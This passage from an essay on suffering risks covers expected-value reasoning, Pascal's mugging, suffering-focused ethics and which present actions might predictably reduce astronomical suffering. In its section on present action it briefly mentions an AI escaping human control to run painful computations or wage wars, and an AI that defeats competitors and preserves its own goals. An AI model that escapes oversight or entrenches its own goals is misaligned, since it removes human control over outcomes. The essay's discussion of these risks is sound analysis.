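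The 20% is easy to dispute. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 0.3% chance that a totalitarian regime entrenches itself in the next century, which would cut the expected time to 150 years. However, that estimate leaves out other kinds of entrenchment. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper published by Forethought, considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. Combined with the 19% median estimate of extinction risk from the 2008 Oxford conference, that view would put the chance of lock-in at 19% or more. But most of that probability might be for the lock-in of good or harmless states.

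The timing of moral revision also matters. In the table, moral revision makes a society less likely to contain large-scale suffering in the first place. If it instead began only after the society had entrenched itself, and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending the suffering each year, the suffering would last about 9,900 years on average. The expected time with large-scale suffering would fall from 10,000 years to 99. Even very slow moral progress would therefore make a large difference, unless entrenchment prevented it completely.

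The three numbers may also depend on each other. A ruler who enjoys cruelty might try harder than most to stay in power, so societies with large-scale suffering could last longer than other entrenched societies. Or they might end sooner, because their victims resist. The calculation should use the duration of societies with large-scale suffering, not the average for all entrenched societies.

Expected years leave out the number of victims, so they don't measure total suffering. Suppose the starting case is a state on Earth with 10 billion victims at any time. It would produce an expected 10^14 years of individual misery. A state that covered a million such planets but was a thousand times less likely would have an expected duration of 10 years, yet it would produce a thousand times as much expected misery. The least likely scenarios can therefore dominate the total, and many people object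 to this kind of reasoning.

### Should tiny probabilities count?

Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is a good bet, because the possible reward is infinite and the possible loss is finite. In a modern variation called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for $100 and promises to repay an infinite amount tomorrow. Someone who cared only about expected gains would have to hand over the money unless she was certain that the stranger was lying. This seems absurd, and concern about s-risks could be a similar mistake. For example, a one in a trillion chance of 10^25 victims amounts to an expected 10 trillion victims, roughly a hundred times the number of humans who have ever lived.

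One solution is to ignore extremely small probabilities. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that any cut-off, such as one in a million or one in a trillion, seems somewhat arbitrary. The result also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. If an s-risk could happen in a thousand separate ways, each with a one-in-a-million chance, a person might ignore them all, yet their combined chance would be about one in a thousand, which is higher than many risks people insure against.

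The Center argues that s-risks are likely enough to take seriously even if we ignore tiny probabilities. It gives four reasons:

- Large-scale suffering could come about in many independent ways, so ruling out one of them would not rule out the rest.
- The causes are familiar. Cruelty, indifference and nature have all produced enormous suffering already.
- New technology gives people more ways to cause suffering, including some that nobody has thought of.
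- The future population could be so large that a disaster affecting a tiny share of it would still involve an astronomical number of victims.

These are good reasons to reject a probability as low as one in a trillion for s-risks in general, but they are less convincing for suffering that lasts millions of years. Many of the routes to a lasting bad state would require someone to keep a society stable for that long. If that is impossible, so are most of those routes. Past atrocities are evidence that people can cause suffering on a large scale, but not that they could keep a society unchanged for a million years.

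The chance that an s-risk will happen also differs from the chance that a particular person can prevent it. The first might be 1%, while the second could be less than one in a billion. Tarsney, for example, modeled a $1 million grant as changing the probability of a good future state by only 2 × 10^-14. But many ordinary decisions also involve a very small chance of making a difference. A voter is very unlikely to decide a national election, yet many people still think voting is worthwhile. If ten thousand people each reduce a risk by one in a billion, together they reduce it by one in 100,000.

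Another way to avoid Pascal's mugging is to put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes this idea as intuitive for good outcomes. A happy society of a hundred billion people seems so good that few of us would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better.

A similar limit on how bad an outcome can be is much less plausible. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines that the solar system is about to fill with people living very long lives in terrible pain. A machine could end civilisation painlessly before this happens, but if it fails, there will be ten times as many victims. If ten times as many victims make the outcome ten times as bad, we should use the machine only if it has more than a 90% chance of working. (The paper gives the threshold as less than 10%, apparently because it swapped the two outcomes.) The 90%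 threshold seems at least fairly reasonable, and it implies that an outcome keeps getting worse as the number of victims grows.

If there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad it can be, a tiny probability of a terrible outcome can make the future bad in expectation. People could in principle reach about 10^22 star systems. *Beyond Existential Risk* calculates that if a single happy solar system were already close to the best possible outcome, humanity's survival would be bad in expectation if there were more than a one in 10^22 chance that someone would fill all of those systems with suffering. The paper presents this as a problem for the view, not as a reason to want extinction. Limiting the value of good outcomes keeps tiny chances of enormous good from dominating decisions, but tiny chances of enormous suffering can still dominate them.

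### How different values weigh the same forecast

People can agree on every probability and still disagree about how much the future is worth. Suppose the 20% chance of entrenchment consists of a 19% chance of a happy society and a 1% chance of a miserable one, each lasting a million years. The happy society produces one unit of happiness a year and no suffering, while the miserable one produces one unit of suffering a year and no happiness. If we ignore everything else, the expected totals are 190,000 units of happiness and 10,000 of suffering.

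| Moral view | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|
| Suffering and happiness count equally | +180,000 |
| Suffering counts 10 times as much | +90,000 |
| Suffering counts 100 times as much | -810,000 |
| Creating happy lives is neutral, and creating miserable ones is bad | -10,000 |
| No amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering | Negative, however much happiness there is |

The forecast future contains 19 times as much happiness as suffering, so its net value is negative if a unit of suffering counts more than 19 times as much as a unit of happiness.

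The same differences affect priorities. Suppose one project lowers the chance of the miserable society from 1% to 0.9% and raises the chance of the happy one by the same amount. Another reduces the risk of earlier extinction by one percentage point. If suffering and happiness count equally, the first project is worth 2,000 units and the second 1,800, so they are almost equally good. If suffering counts 100 times as much, the first is worth 101,000 units and the second does harm, because it makes a future with negative expected value more likely.

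Brauner and Grosse-Holz defend efforts to reduce extinction risk against this kind of argument. They begin with a simple extrapolation in which humans spread to other planets along with farmed and wild animals. In their model, the outcome is good if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. The square root gives small animals much more weight. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a thousandth of a human instead of a millionth. This changes the result because there are vast numbers of small wild animals whose lives may be bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that extrapolation doesn't settle the question.

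Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in their argument about preferences. If future agents are more likely to want happiness than suffering for others, they will probably use more of their resources to create happiness than to create suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore think that space colonisation would be good according to most moral views concerned with welfare, though not an overwhelming majority, and bad only according to views that give fairly strong priority to avoiding bad outcomes.

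This doesn't answer people who hold such views. They can accept that happiness will be far more common than suffering and still think that it can't make up for what the victims go through. They can also argue that weighing the two equally leads to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. If happiness and suffering simply add up, a world of extremely happy people with no suffering would be worse than a world with billions of people in agony, as long as the second world also contained enough people whose lives were barely worth living.

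But strongly suffering-focused views have strange implications too. If no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, a mediocre world with no risk of such suffering is better than a near-perfect one with a one-in-a-trillion risk of a single hour of it. Here the problem of tiny probabilities arises again, even without a large number of victims.

Some people think that extinction is worse than a risky future because survivors could still change course. If later generations discovered that settling space would do more harm than good, they could decide against it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this "option value" is fairly small, because people who would hold back for moral reasons would probably settle space humanely anyway, while the worst futures would have indifferent or malicious rulers who would not hold back. In their model, which uses arbitrary units and gives the future a 90%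 chance of being worth between -0.9 and 0.9, the option to hold back adds only 0.07. DiGiovanni makes a similar point and adds that if people settled space before they had thought carefully about their values, the distances between settlements could make it hard for them to cooperate later.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also consider that, without humans, aliens or another species that evolved on Earth might settle space and cause more suffering than humans would. This should make pessimists less opposed to human survival. Tomasik calculates how likely alien settlement would have to be for human settlement to cause less expected suffering. If human settlers caused half as much suffering as aliens, the chance that aliens would otherwise settle the same region would have to be more than 50%. If there is also a 50% chance that human values stop guiding the settlement, and the result is then as bad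 as alien settlement, the threshold rises to 75%. Tomasik doubts that anyone can be this confident about aliens, though he says the possibility of alien settlement is a main reason he remains uncertain.

Humans might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. In a rough calculation, Brauner and Grosse-Holz find that this relief could outweigh the suffering humans would create. They assume that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on the opposite. If the ratio were 10 to 1, all else equal, humans would create more suffering than they relieved. There is no good evidence for either ratio.

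The practical disagreement is smaller than it looks from the table. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that work against extinction often promotes peace and international cooperation, which people with suffering-focused views also want. They think even someone with the most sceptical combination of views would consider such work roughly neutral. Suffering-focused writers generally don't conclude that anyone should try to cause extinction. Tomasik prefers to bargain for safeguards with people who want to settle space, because opposing them outright would probably fail and could discredit the cause of reducing suffering.

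DiGiovanni argues that people who are unsure which moral view is right have a further reason to work on s-risks, since moral views differ much less about severe suffering than about what makes a future good. Others think moral uncertainty is a reason to prevent extinction instead, so that humanity has time to work out which view is right. That argument relies on option value, the benefit of being able to choose later, so it is weakest for the futures that people worried about s-risks fear most.

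### Can present action predictably help?

Even if s-risks deserve a lot of weight, it may be impossible to know which actions reduce them, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. A law that protects digital minds today might lead to a backlash in fifty years, or encourage people to create many more such minds. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of lowering the probability of a bad million-year state by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. In expectation, it prevents 200 years of large-scale suffering. If the chances are 51% and 49%, it prevents only 20 years, and if we can't tell whether the project is more likely to help or harm, we have no reason to expect any benefit.

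DiGiovanni suggests two ways to deal with this. One is to look for near-term events that could lock in conditions for large-scale suffering, and try to prevent them. People then only need to predict what happens before lock-in, because those conditions will persist by themselves afterward. The main candidate for such an event is the creation of the first AI system that can both defeat its competitors and preserve its own goals. It may still be hard to tell which states are more likely to contain suffering, or to stop the world from drifting gradually into a bad one.

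The other approach is to leave the details to later generations, who will know more about the dangers, and try to help them respond. For example, people could promote a strong norm against actions that risk immense suffering. This approach doesn't depend on any particular forecast, but later generations must be willing and able to use what they inherit. A norm would achieve little if it disappeared before anyone needed it, or if one group seized power and ignored it.

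It can be hard to tell which actions would help, and work on AI alignment is an example. Alignment could prevent an AI from escaping human control and running huge numbers of painful computations or fighting destructive wars with other AIs. But an aligned AI could also help a sadistic dictator, or help well-meaning people spread sentient life with little concern for how that life would feel. A small improvement in alignment could even make a "near miss" more likely. DiGiovanni therefore doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks. He is more confident about research on preventing conflicts between AI systems, which is narrower and has fewer people working on it.

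He also argues that it is better to focus on preventing the worst futures than on removing suffering from typical ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future with a thousand times as much suffering as the typical one. It would account for about ten times as much expected suffering as all the typical futures together. Later generations may also deal with familiar problems such as disease and poverty without our help. This reasoning works only if most of the expected suffering comes from a few causes that people can influence. If there were many unrelated causes, there would be no single event to prevent.

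*Beyond Existential Risk* offers a different reason to think that present action could matter. It criticises Maxipok, Nick Bostrom's principle that people who want to do the most good should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. That principle would make sense if every future were either close to the best possible or almost worthless. The paper argues that many futures could fall in between, because different groups may divide up the resources of space. One group might create excellent lives on its planets while another wastes its share or fills it with suffering.

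Its main example is a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would permanently make the future 5% worse. If survival without this government is worth 1 unit, the expected value is 0.99 without it and 0.95 with it. Under Maxipok, the government should still be created, because only the risk of catastrophe counts.

Mixed futures make it easier for an s-risk to happen, because nobody has to take over the whole world. If many groups settle a million star systems, a group with only 1% of the systems would control 10,000. It could cause suffering on an astronomical scale while most people elsewhere lived well. If star systems are easy to defend, the other groups might be unable to stop it.

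But mixed futures also give people more chances to help. In an all-or-nothing future, an action matters only if it changes the overall outcome. In a mixed one, it might reduce the cruel group's share from 1% to 0.9%, which would free 1,000 star systems even though the group still existed. Someone who objects to gambling on tiny probabilities has less reason to object to such an action, because it could be fairly likely to affect a small part of the future. Even a change of this size would be very ambitious for one person.

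*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that people could delay irreversible decisions, for example with a temporary ban on claiming territory in space, or try to improve them by encouraging moral reflection and keeping any single country or company from dominating advanced AI. Neither approach would matter much in the long run if later generations could easily undo the result. If star systems could change hands every few thousand years, a better division at the start would soon make little difference, even if cruel rulers always held some part of space.
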